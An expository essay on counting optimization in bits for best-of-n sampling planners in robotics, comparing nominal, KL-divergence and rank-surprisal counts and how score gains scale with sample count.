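# Counting optimization in bits when a planner keeps the best of n sampled plans

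## What is best-of-n planning, and why count it in bits?

In best-of-n planning, a controller draws n candidate sequences of actions at random, uses a model to predict what each would lead to, and keeps the sequence with the best prediction. It carries out the beginning of that sequence, then plans again from the new state. The method belongs to a family of techniques called model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly solves a short planning problem while the system it controls is moving. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) traces the family back to the late 1960s and lists chemical plants, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots among its uses. Robotics researchers often call the sampling version random shooting.

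A best-of-n planner samples n plans and keeps one. Information theory measures a choice of one among n as log₂ n bits, so a planner that samples 128 candidates makes a 7-bit choice. This number is easy to calculate from the sample count, but it is much less clear what it means, and in particular whether 7 bits per plan correspond to any definite degree of influence over the world.

### One round of planning

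Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, describe an agent that works much like a small robot with a camera on its head. It moves around a simulated arena, and its task is to eat three apples by getting close to them. Two lie in the open; the third sits behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts at most 900 time steps, about 15 seconds of play. One round of planning goes like this:

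1. The agent takes in the camera images of the episode so far.
2. It draws 128 random plans, each 100 actions long. Every plan turns left or right for a random number of steps and then goes straight ahead.
3. It imagines each plan. A neural network trained on recordings of people exploring the arena predicts what the camera would show after every action. A second network, trained on human ratings, turns each predicted picture into a reward.
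4. It keeps the plan with the highest total predicted reward and carries out the first 50 of its 100 actions.
5. It returns to the first step, with new images and a fresh set of 128 plans.

The *proposal distribution* is the distribution from which the planner draws its candidates before scoring them. Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva (2026), in *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples*, sample action sequences uniformly from everything the machine can do. A proposal distribution can also incorporate prior knowledge. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes planners that draw each action from a bell curve centred on what a trained policy would do, because uniform sampling scales badly to long sequences. The driving agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) chooses among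 only 15 sequences, which its designers made sure were sensible, such as braking or driving straight on.

The apple agent considers only plans that turn first and then go straight. With three moves (left, right, forward), there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible plans of 100 actions, and naming one takes about 158 bits. If each plan commits to a single direction and turns at a fixed rate, the rule leaves 201 plans, and 7.7 bits are enough. The designers had therefore ruled out almost all possible plans before the agent scored any. The figure log₂ n counts only the selection that scoring makes among plans drawn from the proposal distribution, not this earlier restriction.

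The *score* is what the planner's model predicts for a plan. Rochkoulets and colleagues use the usual form, a sum of predicted rewards in which later ones count for less:

score = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1)

Here r₀ is the predicted reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and H is the *planning horizon*, the number of future steps that each candidate covers. The apple agent has H = 100 and γ = 0.99, so a reward at the last imagined step has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and later rewards have none. Howell and colleagues call this myopia the core limitation of predictive control, but add that such controllers can often manage tasks that take much longer than the horizon.

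A plan also has a *true value*, which is what it would yield if the controller carried it out in the world. The score matches the true value only to the extent that the model is accurate. Rochkoulets and colleagues warn that a planner can exploit a learned model's errors, because it picks the plan with the highest score whether or not that score is accurate.

The last ingredient is the *replanning loop*, the cycle of observing, planning, executing the start of the plan and planning again. A control textbook from Pearson calls a system open-loop if the controller computes its action without measuring the output it is trying to control, and closed-loop if that measurement feeds back into the computation. A robot that chose one long plan and ran it to the end with its camera off would be under open-loop control. The apple agent combines the two by executing 50 actions, a little under a second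 of play, without using what it sees, then looking again and making a new plan. The planner of Rochkoulets and colleagues observes and replans after every action.

Replanning discards the rest of a plan the controller has already computed. The usual justification is that predictions drift, and *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) points out that planning again from the actual state stops the model's errors from accumulating. Howell and colleagues, who compare predictive control to surfing rather than mountain climbing, add that the world changes while a controller refines its plan. The problem it is solving goes out of date, so a quick rough choice followed by a new measurement often does better than a careful optimum.

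Some sampling planners use several candidates instead of keeping only the best one. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers several popular examples, including MPPI, which takes a weighted average of all the candidates, and the cross-entropy method, which uses the best few to adjust the proposal distribution and then samples again. The count of one in n does not apply to these methods as it stands. It also needs care with predictive sampling, the planner that Howell and colleagues present. That planner keeps the best of n, but one of the n is the previous plan and the rest are noisy copies of it.

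### Counting by halves

The word "bit", short for "binary digit", first appeared in print in Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication, according to MIT's *Information Theory*. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Narrowing four options to one takes two halvings, or 2 bits, and narrowing eight to one takes 3 bits. In general, singling out one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. For a planner that keeps one of n candidates, this figure is the *nominal count*. It need not be a whole number. For the driving agent with 15 candidates, it is about 3.9 bits.

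We take the logarithm of n mostly because successive choices multiply the possibilities. Two rounds with 128 candidates each allow 16,384 combinations, and adding 7 bits and 7 bits to get 14 is easier than multiplying. The logarithm also reflects how much work selection takes. Each further bit requires twice as many candidates, so the apple agent must imagine another 128 plans to gain an eighth bit, as many as for the first seven bits together. The count also ignores the units of the score, so we can compare a planner that maximizes apples with one that minimizes fuel. Shannon's bits measure information on one scale in very different settings, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) expresses the hope that optimization has a similar scale.

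Counting by halves works when selection settles the matter completely. Often it only shifts the odds, and then the right tool is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. In words: take the distribution after selection, and for each possible outcome ask how many times more likely selection has made it. Take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the outcomes as they occur after selection. If Q is the distribution before and P the distribution after,

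D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ ( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over all outcomes x. In the case where Q gives eight options equal chances and P puts everything on one of them, the formula returns log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as halving.

A case with two outcomes shows how the figures can part. Suppose an apple lies to the robot's left. The proposal distribution turns left or right with equal chance, and every plan that turns left scores higher than every plan that turns right. The planner draws two plans and keeps the better one. It will turn right only if both draws turn right, which happens one time in four, so selection has raised the chance of a left turn from 1/2 to 3/4. The divergence is

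¾ · log₂(1.5) + ¼ · log₂(0.5) = 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits.

Recording which of the two plans the planner kept takes one bit, but the choice shifts the distribution of turn directions by only a fifth of a bit. Half the time both plans turn the same way, so choosing between them doesn't affect the direction.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same (TU Berlin, *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)*). It is also not symmetric, so swapping P and Q in the example changes the result to 0.21 bits. From here on, *KL bits* means the divergence of the distribution after selection from the distribution before it. For best-of-n selection, this is at most log₂ n, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a tighter bound.

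Many papers use natural logarithms instead and measure in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the 0.19 bits in the example are 0.13 nats.

### A selector inside a controller

Abram Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimizer" for two things that deserve separate names. A selection process can try any option in its search space, gets feedback on each one it tries, and outputs a single choice at the end. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, "gets to traverse exactly one path". It cannot try an outcome and then undo it, and each move changes which moves are available later.

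A best-of-n planner is both a selector and a controller. Within a round, the apple agent is a selector. It compares the scores of 128 imagined plans, and imagining a bad one does no damage. Between rounds it is a controller, because after it walks 50 steps to the left, its next 128 plans start from there. The difference matters to anyone who studies such a planner. When the agent once turned away from a visible apple, Rahtz and colleagues could look up the plans it had imagined and rejected, and they found that going to the apple was among them. To learn what the rejected plans would really have done in the arena, someone has to restore the arena to its earlier state and run them. *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, which executes every candidate in turn from the same stored starting state. A planner in ordinary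 operation has no stored state to return to, so it learns the real outcome of only the candidate it executes.

Demski notes that a controller with a search inside it, such as a chess program, can be measured in two ways. As a selector, it is as good as its chosen options are according to its own model. As a controller, it is as good as the results it gets in the real environment. Demski likens mixing up the two to confusing a map with the territory. The nominal count belongs with the map, and even there it is a fairly limited measure, since it records how many options the selector had but not how much better the chosen one scored. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the older proposal from which Demski's essay starts, belongs with the territory. It expresses in bits how improbable an equally good result would be without any optimization.

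Demski was not fully satisfied with the distinction, and suggested near the end of the essay that it may be better for classifying kinds of analysis than kinds of machine. This weaker reading is enough for best-of-n planning, because the question is how two measurements of the same machine relate.

Measuring results requires a point of comparison, and Demski observed that for a controller it is "less clear how to define an un-optimized baseline". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution, which describes what happens if nobody acts or if the agent takes some default action. One commenter on that essay objected that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically". For a planner that samples, a fairly natural baseline is the same planner without the scoring. It still observes, draws a plan, runs the first part of it and draws again, but it always uses the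 first candidate drawn. This *unselected baseline* is best-of-n planning with n = 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the nominal count is zero exactly when there is no selection. The objection still has some force, because a planner with a skilled proposal distribution has a skilled baseline, and the same success will look like less optimization when measured against it.

Rahtz and colleagues ran a similar comparison. In the version of the arena with a cliff edge, their planner ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half its episodes. But they designed the random agent by hand, limiting it to 5 turning actions or 20 forward steps at a time, and tuned both limits to maximize the apples eaten. The unselected baseline would instead draw from the planner's own proposals. If the number of turning steps is equally likely to be anything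 from 0 to 100, the baseline would spend the first 50 actions turning on the spot in about half of all rounds, and it would very probably eat less than one apple on average.

In a full episode, the apple agent plans up to 18 times, at 7 bits each time, and discards half of every plan it chooses. We still need to work out whether those choices add up to 126 bits, and how much of the total is reflected in the number of apples eaten.

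## How many bits is one choice among n candidates?

The apple agent's choice among 128 plans nominally counts as 7 bits. Two other calculations give 5.6 and 7.8 bits, and people loosely describe all three as "log n bits". The differences are small for one round, but if the bits simply added up over the 18 rounds of an episode, the lowest and highest totals would be 41 bits apart.

*How to measure optimisation power*, a short forum post, quotes a wiki definition that gives 19.9 bits to any solution so good that matching it would take a million random tries. The post then asks "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?" The phrase could mean drawing plans until one that good turns up, which takes a million draws on average, or drawing exactly a million and keeping the best. The two differ because a batch of a million has a 37% chance of containing no one-in-a-million plan, and some batches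 contain a plan much better than that.

### From scores to ranks

We can compute all three counts from ranks instead of scores. A plan's *rank* u is the fraction of the proposal distribution that scores no better than it does, so a plan with rank 0.9 is at the edge of the top tenth. If we assume for now that no two draws have the same score, the rank of a single random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the score measures.

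The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do. Each has a chance u of that, and the draws are independent, so

chance that the best of n has rank below u = uⁿ.

With n = 100, the best plan misses the top 1% with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The slope of uⁿ, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is the density of the best plan's rank, and it is also the factor by which selection changes the chance of a plan with rank u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the same density. For n = 100, the plan at the top becomes 100 times as likely as under the proposal distribution. The factor falls below 1 at a rank of about 0.955, so selection makes only the top 4.5% of plans more likely and the rest less likely.

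### Three counts from one curve

The **nominal count** is log₂ n bits, the length of the label that identifies which candidate the planner kept. It depends only on n, so a planner that picked one of 128 candidates without using their scores would need the same 7-bit label as one that kept the best.

**KL bits.** The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹, taken over the plans that the planner keeps:

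KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u).

For a single uniform draw, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The draw with the highest rank has the smallest −ln u, and the smallest of n such variables averages 1/n. The average of ln u for the kept plan is therefore −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For large n, this is log₂ n − 1.44 bits. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive the formula the same way in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*.

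The missing 1.44 bits are information about the discarded plans, which the nominal count includes and the KL count leaves out. Someone who learns that candidate 57 won also learns that the other 127 all scored lower. If the winner has rank u, the other n − 1 draws all fall below it with probability uⁿ⁻¹. The surprisal of that event (the negative log of its probability) averages (n − 1)/n nats, which is exactly the term that the formula subtracts.

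OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* presents KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". It calls log n the naive guess for best-of-n, because keeping the best of n samples is roughly like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. A planner that drew plans until one landed in the top 1/n would have a KL divergence of exactly log₂ n bits. It would need n draws on average, the same number as best-of-n, but some searches would take far more, and the planner would have to know where the top 1/n begins.

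The *rank surprisal* of the kept plan is −log₂(1 − u), where 1 − u is the chance that one fresh draw would do at least as well. For a single draw, rank surprisal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat. The rank surprisal of the best of n plans is the largest of n such values, and *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) derives the average of that maximum with an argument about waiting times.

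Picture n alarm clocks that ring at random times, each after an average wait of one hour. The first ring comes after 1/n hours on average. An exponential wait has no memory, so the remaining n − 1 clocks are then as good as new, and the next ring takes another 1/(n − 1) hours. The last clock alone takes a full hour. The average time until all have rung is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

the n-th harmonic number. *Online Pen Testing* (2022) gets the same result by direct integration. For large n, the sum is close to ln n + 0.58 nats, or log₂ n + 0.83 bits.

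The three counts, all in bits, compare as follows:

| n | Nominal count | KL bits | Expected rank surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 7.48 |
| 1000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |

Which column to use depends on the question. With 100 candidates, logging which one won takes 6.64 bits per round, the nominal count. The KL figure, 5.22 bits, measures how far selection has moved the distribution of plans. The expected rank surprisal, 7.48 bits, measures how unlikely one new draw would be to score at least as well as the kept plan. None of the three gives the gain in score, which depends on how widely the scores spread. For the million tries in the forum post, the nominal count is 19.9 bits, the KL figure is 18.5 bits and the expected rank surprisal is 20.8 bits.

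Once n is large, each doubling adds almost exactly one bit to every column, so the choice of count hardly affects a comparison between a planner with 128 samples and one with 256. But comparing one planner's KL figure with another's rank surprisal would be meaningless, because the counts differ, by a factor of nearly eight at n = 2.

Rank surprisal counts luck as well as selection. With n = 1 the other two counts are zero, but the expected rank surprisal is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* scores outcomes by rank surprisal, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the rule with the second best of eight outcomes, which scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. Picking one of the eight at random would score 1.09 bits on average. At n = 100, the standard deviation of the rank surprisal in a single round is about 1.8 bits, so one measured value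 is weak evidence of how many candidates the planner compared.

### An upper bound that passed for an identity

The KL formula became popular in work on language models, where best-of-n sampling chooses among candidate answers rather than plans. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as an identity. OpenAI had stated it for distributions without point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. Neither language models nor planners with a finite list of possible plans meet that condition.

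The proof depends on how much of the rank scale a plan covers. A plan with probability 0.1 covers a tenth of the scale rather than a single point, and best-of-n keeps it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, where a and b are the lower and upper ends of its interval. The formula also counts bits for favouring the upper part of that interval over the lower part. Both parts are the same plan, so the formula overcounts. Beirami and colleagues show that this excess is itself a KL divergence, which can never be negative.

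Their example has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. This is the earlier case of the robot with an apple to its left, now with n draws instead of two. The planner turns the wrong way only if all n draws do, so the chance of a wrong turn is 1/2ⁿ. The divergence is

KL = 1 − h(1/2ⁿ) bits,

where h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With two draws the result is 0.19 bits, as before, while the formula gives 0.28. With ten draws the planner turns the right way 99.9% of the time and the true figure is 0.99 bits, against 2.02 from the formula. The true figure never exceeds 1 bit, because a planner that always turns left has only doubled the chance of a left turn. The formula keeps growing without limit.

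How far can a designer trust the formula, then? Beirami and colleagues bound the error by

2n(n − 1) · (chance that two draws are the same plan) nats.

A batch has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this is four times the expected number of matching pairs. The chance that a given pair matches is at most δ, the probability of the most likely plan, and the formula is accurate when n²·δ is much less than 1.

That condition is sufficient, but it is much stricter than necessary. The apple agent is a good test. Treat its 201 possible plans as equally likely, with no tied scores. A batch of 128 then contains about 40 matching pairs, and the bound allows an error of 162 nats, which tells us nothing. The exact divergence is 5.54 bits, and the formula gives 5.57. The table below compares the formula with exact values, in bits, for 201 and for 2 equally likely plans:

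| n | Formula | 201 plans | 2 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 5.57 | 5.54 | 1.00 |
| 1000 | 8.52 | 7.59 | 1.00 |

Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted uniform distributions over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outcomes. Each curve follows the formula at first and flattens when n is near the number of outcomes. For 201 plans, the ceiling is log₂ 201, or 7.65 bits. With 1,000 samples, a planner already keeps the best plan 99.3% of the time, so more samples would add almost nothing.

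For proposal distributions far from uniform, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that needs only n and the probability of the plan kept. They conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this. A planner's designer can usually compute the kept plan's probability because the designer chose the proposal distribution.

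Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound differently, using the exponential variables that give the rank surprisal. The proof holds even when different outcomes share a score. Mroueh also showed that for the formula to be exact, the scores must vary continuously and each must belong to a single outcome.

### When extra samples stop adding bits

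Tied scores lower the maximum divergence further. Choi and colleagues give the limit for m equally likely items, k of which share the top score. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a uniform choice among those k items, and the divergence cannot exceed log₂(m/k) bits.

If a planner scores a plan 1 when it reaches a target within the horizon and 0 otherwise, and a quarter of all plans reach it, the KL count cannot exceed 2 bits, however many different plans there are. Sixteen samples already achieve 1.90 bits, so further samples can add at most 0.10. If the target lies beyond the horizon, every plan scores 0 and the planner chooses at random. The KL count and the rank surprisal are then both zero, while the nominal count for 16 samples is still 4 bits. Learned models seldom produce exact ties, so a planner that uses one will usually select on some tiny difference, and the KL count will be high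 whether or not that difference is meaningful.

Even with few actions, a planner can have many distinct plans to choose from, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The planner in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) plays a lunar landing game with four possible actions and samples 384 sequences of 25 steps at a time. There are 4²⁵ such sequences, about 10¹⁵, so uniform draws would almost never repeat. With a horizon of 3 steps, there would be only 64 sequences and a ceiling of 6 bits, below the nominal log₂ 384 ≈ 8.6 bits.

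A planner can sample nearly the same plan many times even when the space of plans is huge. The lunar planner uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the proposal distribution. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this refitting can narrow the distribution until later candidates are nearly identical. If refitting gave the favoured action a 90% chance at each of the 25 steps, the favoured sequence would have a probability of 7%. If that sequence also had the top score, further selection from the refitted distribution could add at most 3.8 bits.

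Clipping has a similar effect. The planner in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) draws actions from a bell curve and moves any that fall outside the machine's limits to the nearest limit. In a one-step plan that sets only the throttle, centring the curve on full throttle turns half the draws into exactly full throttle. If that is the best action, the ceiling is 1 bit, as in the two-outcome example. Centring the curve one standard deviation below the limit raises the ceiling to 2.7 bits. Clipping matters much less for long plans, because a whole sequence repeats only if every action in it hits a limit.

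Noise in the scores can also limit the number of bits. *ExpBoN* (2026) analyses a rule that adds random noise to each score before picking the highest. The divergence is at most log₂ n bits, but it also has a second limit that depends on the size of the noise relative to the range of the scores. When the noise scale equals the full range, this second limit is 0.72 bits for any n.

The curve can flatten before selection reaches its ceiling. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with five outcomes, where the best has a 1 in 10,000 probability and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence levels off near 2 bits once the planner reliably finds the best of the four common outcomes. It stays there until n approaches 10,000 and the rare outcome begins to turn up, then climbs towards 13.3 bits. A planner with four obvious manoeuvres and one rare, excellent one would behave the same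 way, and tests with a few hundred samples would give little sign of the later rise.

All these figures assume that the planner draws its candidates independently. The driving agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* draws only some of its 15 candidates this way, because the others are predefined. If all 15 were fixed and different, the planner would always have the best one available, and choosing it rather than picking from the list at random would count as the full log₂ 15, or 3.9 KL bits. If the planner instead drew 15 times at random from the same list, with repeats allowed, it would miss the best candidate 36% of the time, and its choice would count as only 2.5 KL bits.

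## How much better does the plan get with each extra bit?

Seven bits of selection rank the apple agent's chosen plan at about the top 1% of its proposal distribution. How much this improves the plan's score depends on how widely the scores spread, and especially on how they thin out near the top. If every plan scores between 9.9 and 10.1, a plan in the top 1% is hardly better than an average one, but if scores run from 0 to 1,000, the same seven bits may add hundreds of points.

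### Normal scores

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The expected best of n has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a table of values from numerical integration. The table works for any normal distribution, because multiplying an entry by σ and adding the mean gives the expected best score.

| n | Nominal count (bits) | Expected best, in σ above the mean | √(2 ln n) |
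|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

Each extra bit improves the plan less than the one before, yet requires doubling the number of candidates. Going from one candidate to two gains 0.56σ. Going from 64 to 128, the apple agent's seventh bit, gains 0.25σ, and an eighth bit would gain 0.23σ. Doubling the gain of a 100-sample planner, from 2.5σ to 5σ, would take about two million samples.

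The last column gives a common approximation, √(2 ln n). The chance that a normal score lies more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n). The approximation grows at the right rate but is too high, and its relative error shrinks very slowly. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate that it is still 6% too high at a billion samples and urge people to stop using it unless n is "fantastically large".

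A recommended estimate of the best plan's expected score is the score that a fraction 0.56/n of the distribution exceeds. This follows from the expected rank surprisal, which is about ln n + 0.58 nats, because a plan with exactly that surprisal has e^(−0.58)/n, or 0.56/n, of the distribution above it. For 10,000 samples, the estimate is 3.86σ and the true value is 3.85σ. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which needs no normal table and covers n from 2 to 100 million.

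### Other distributions

Returns per bit diminish when scores are normally distributed, but other distributions behave differently. The next table gives the expected best score for four of them. Their units differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| n | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Normal (mean 0, σ = 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Power law (α = 2, minimum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
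| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1000 | 0.9990 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 177 |

We can derive the pattern in each column by finding the score of a plan whose rank surprisal is s nats, meaning that a fraction e^(−s) of plans score higher.

- **Uniform scores:** the score is 1 − e^(−s). The expected gap between the best plan and the maximum is 1/(n + 1), so each extra bit roughly halves a gap that is soon too small to matter.
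- **Exponential scores:** the score is s itself. The expected best is the harmonic sum from the alarm clocks, and once n is large every doubling adds ln 2, or 0.69 times the mean.
- **Power-law scores:** the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), so the score is e^(s/α). Every doubling multiplies the expected best by 2^(1/α), or 1.41 when α = 2, and later bits are therefore worth more than early ones.

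*Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) proves the same growth rates for a shopper who picks the best of n products, and shows that for large n only the upper tail matters. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, sorts distributions into bounded, light-tailed and heavy-tailed families. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies these families to best-of-n sampling. They are too coarse to determine the value of a bit, though, because normal and exponential scores are both light-tailed but grow at different rates.

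If the reward at each step has a maximum, the total score has one too. With the apple agent's horizon and discount, and rewards between 0 and 1, no plan could score above 63. A planner that minimizes a cost that can't go below zero also has a ceiling. The gain must eventually level off for these planners, although a score that sums many step rewards may look fairly normal at the sample sizes people use. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports something similar for language models. In its two examples, with 5,000 scored samples each, the body of the distribution was often skewed but the upper tail was close to a truncated normal. This is only indirect evidence about robots, but a designer can check which column fits a planner by plotting a few thousand of its scores.

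### A ceiling on the gain

Mroueh, joined by Apoorva Nitsure for the conference version of the paper, proved a limit that doesn't require the exact distribution of scores. It requires only that the scores be *sub-Gaussian*, which means roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, for every λ,

ln( average of e^(λ·(score − mean)) ) ≤ λ²σ²/2,

with the average taken over the proposal distribution. For normal scores, σ is the standard deviation. For bounded scores, half the range always works.

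The proof starts from a standard inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, that relates averages under two distributions. For any positive λ,

λ · gain ≤ KL + ln( average of e^(λ·(score − mean)) ),

where the gain is the rise in average score due to selection and KL is in nats. The sub-Gaussian condition caps the last term at λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2, and the choice of λ that makes the right side smallest, √(2·KL)/σ, leaves

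gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

With KL in bits, the bound on the gain is 1.18·σ·√KL. For best-of-100, KL is 3.62 nats, so the bound is 2.69σ, and the actual gain for normally distributed scores is 2.51σ. For best-of-10,000, the bound is 4.05σ and the actual gain is 3.85σ. The bound is much looser for scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.5 and n = 100, it is 1.34, which is more than the whole range of scores, while the actual gain is 0.49.

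The limit applies to every selection method, so at a given KL only a proposal distribution with heavier tails can exceed it. Mroueh gives a version for such tails that adds a term proportional to KL, which fits the constant gain per bit in the exponential column. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers a wider range of tails. If the chance of exceeding x falls like e^(−x^θ), the best-of-n gain grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). This is √(log n) for normal scores (θ = 2), log n for exponential scores (θ = 1), and (log n)² when θ = 1/2.

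When scores are normally distributed, best-of-n uses more bits than the best possible method needs for the same gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square-root limit is exact in this case. The method that reaches it multiplies each option's probability by e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger selection. This shifts the whole bell curve upwards without changing its width. A shift of 2.51σ takes 4.54 KL bits this way, while best-of-100 uses 5.22 for the same gain. Best-of-100 uses the extra 0.68 bits because it also makes the scores of its chosen plans less variable, which doesn't raise their average.

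That loss is small, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found it small in practice too. They tested two language models, one on writing summaries and one on giving safe answers. Best-of-n stayed close to the theoretical limit throughout, while three popular training methods fell well short of it. However, reaching the high end of the curve took almost 10,000 samples per query, which they call impractical for deployment.

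### Why blind sampling fails in many dimensions

The exponential cost of bits becomes prohibitive when a plan has many parts that all have to be right. Consider a robot arm with 7 joints and a horizon of 20 steps, so that each plan consists of 140 numbers. Suppose a good plan needs every number to fall in the correct tenth of its range, and the planner draws each one uniformly and independently. One number is right with probability 1/10, which is 3.32 bits. All 140 are right with probability 10^(−140), and the target needs

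140 × log₂ 10 ≈ 465 bits.

The planner would need about 2⁴⁶⁵ candidates. A machine that had scored a billion plans a second since the Big Bang would have reached about 88 bits.

The planner might still make useful progress without hitting the target. Suppose the score is how many of the 140 numbers are right. A random plan gets 14 on average, the best of 128 gets about 24, and the best of a million gets about 34, which still leaves three quarters of the plan wrong.

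The problem remains when the score is smooth. Suppose the score is minus the squared distance from one ideal plan. Close to that plan, halving the remaining gap in score means shrinking the acceptable region by a factor of √2 in each of 140 directions. The region's volume falls by a factor of 2⁷⁰, so the improvement takes 70 more bits, compared with one bit for uniform scores.

In *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, a survey of sampling-based control, Honda (2025) describes the same exponential growth for random shooting. Honda adds that a planner with a fixed budget still finishes on time, but its chance of finding a near-optimal plan drops rapidly as the number of dimensions grows.

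John Wentworth made a similar argument about recruitment in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*. Requiring above-median mathematical skill takes one bit, requiring above-median writing as well takes about two, and a standard that takes k bits requires testing about 2^k people. Testing everyone on Earth provides only about 34 bits, so an employer can't select for more than that. Wentworth contrasts this with training, where the time needed to teach two skills is the sum of the times for each, so the total time grows linearly.

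The obvious objection is that skills are correlated, and someone good at mathematics is more likely than average to write well. Wentworth accepts this but argues that the relationship stays exponential unless the correlations get rapidly stronger as the list of skills grows. The objection is stronger for planners, because the number of bits depends on what fraction of plans are good enough, and many tasks have many good plans. If 10 of the apple agent's 201 possible plans led to an apple, the target would need only 4.3 bits, and a batch of 128 would miss all ten about once in 700 rounds. The arm's 465 bits come from requiring all 140 numbers to be right independently of one another.

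Control engineers also have a counterpart to training. If a planner can compute derivatives of the score, they show which way to adjust each number, so the planner can improve all 140 together. According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the computation this takes typically grows linearly with the horizon and polynomially with the number of state and control variables. But this approach needs usable derivatives, whereas sampling needs only a fast simulator. Honda notes that derivative-based methods can also get stuck at a local optimum.

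### Fewer numbers and better proposals

Planners that rely on sampling first make the problem smaller, for example by describing the plan with fewer numbers. *Sampling Strategy Design for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), which deals with legged robots, samples each control only at a few moments, called knots, and draws a smooth curve through them. With four knots per joint, the arm's 140 numbers become 28, and the target falls from 465 bits to 93. However, the planner can no longer consider plans with jerkier movements than the curve allows. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a similar curve and samples only 20 to 30 trajectories for a four-legged robot and 60 to 70 for a humanoid.

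Ninety-three bits are still far too many, so the remaining reduction has to come from the proposal distribution. If each of the 28 numbers had an even chance of being right, hitting the target would take 28 bits, or about 270 million candidates. At an 80% chance each, it would take 9 bits, or about 500 candidates. Honda surveys several ways to get such proposals. The planner can start from its previous plan, draw smoother noise, use derivatives to move samples toward better plans, or sample around the output of a trained policy.

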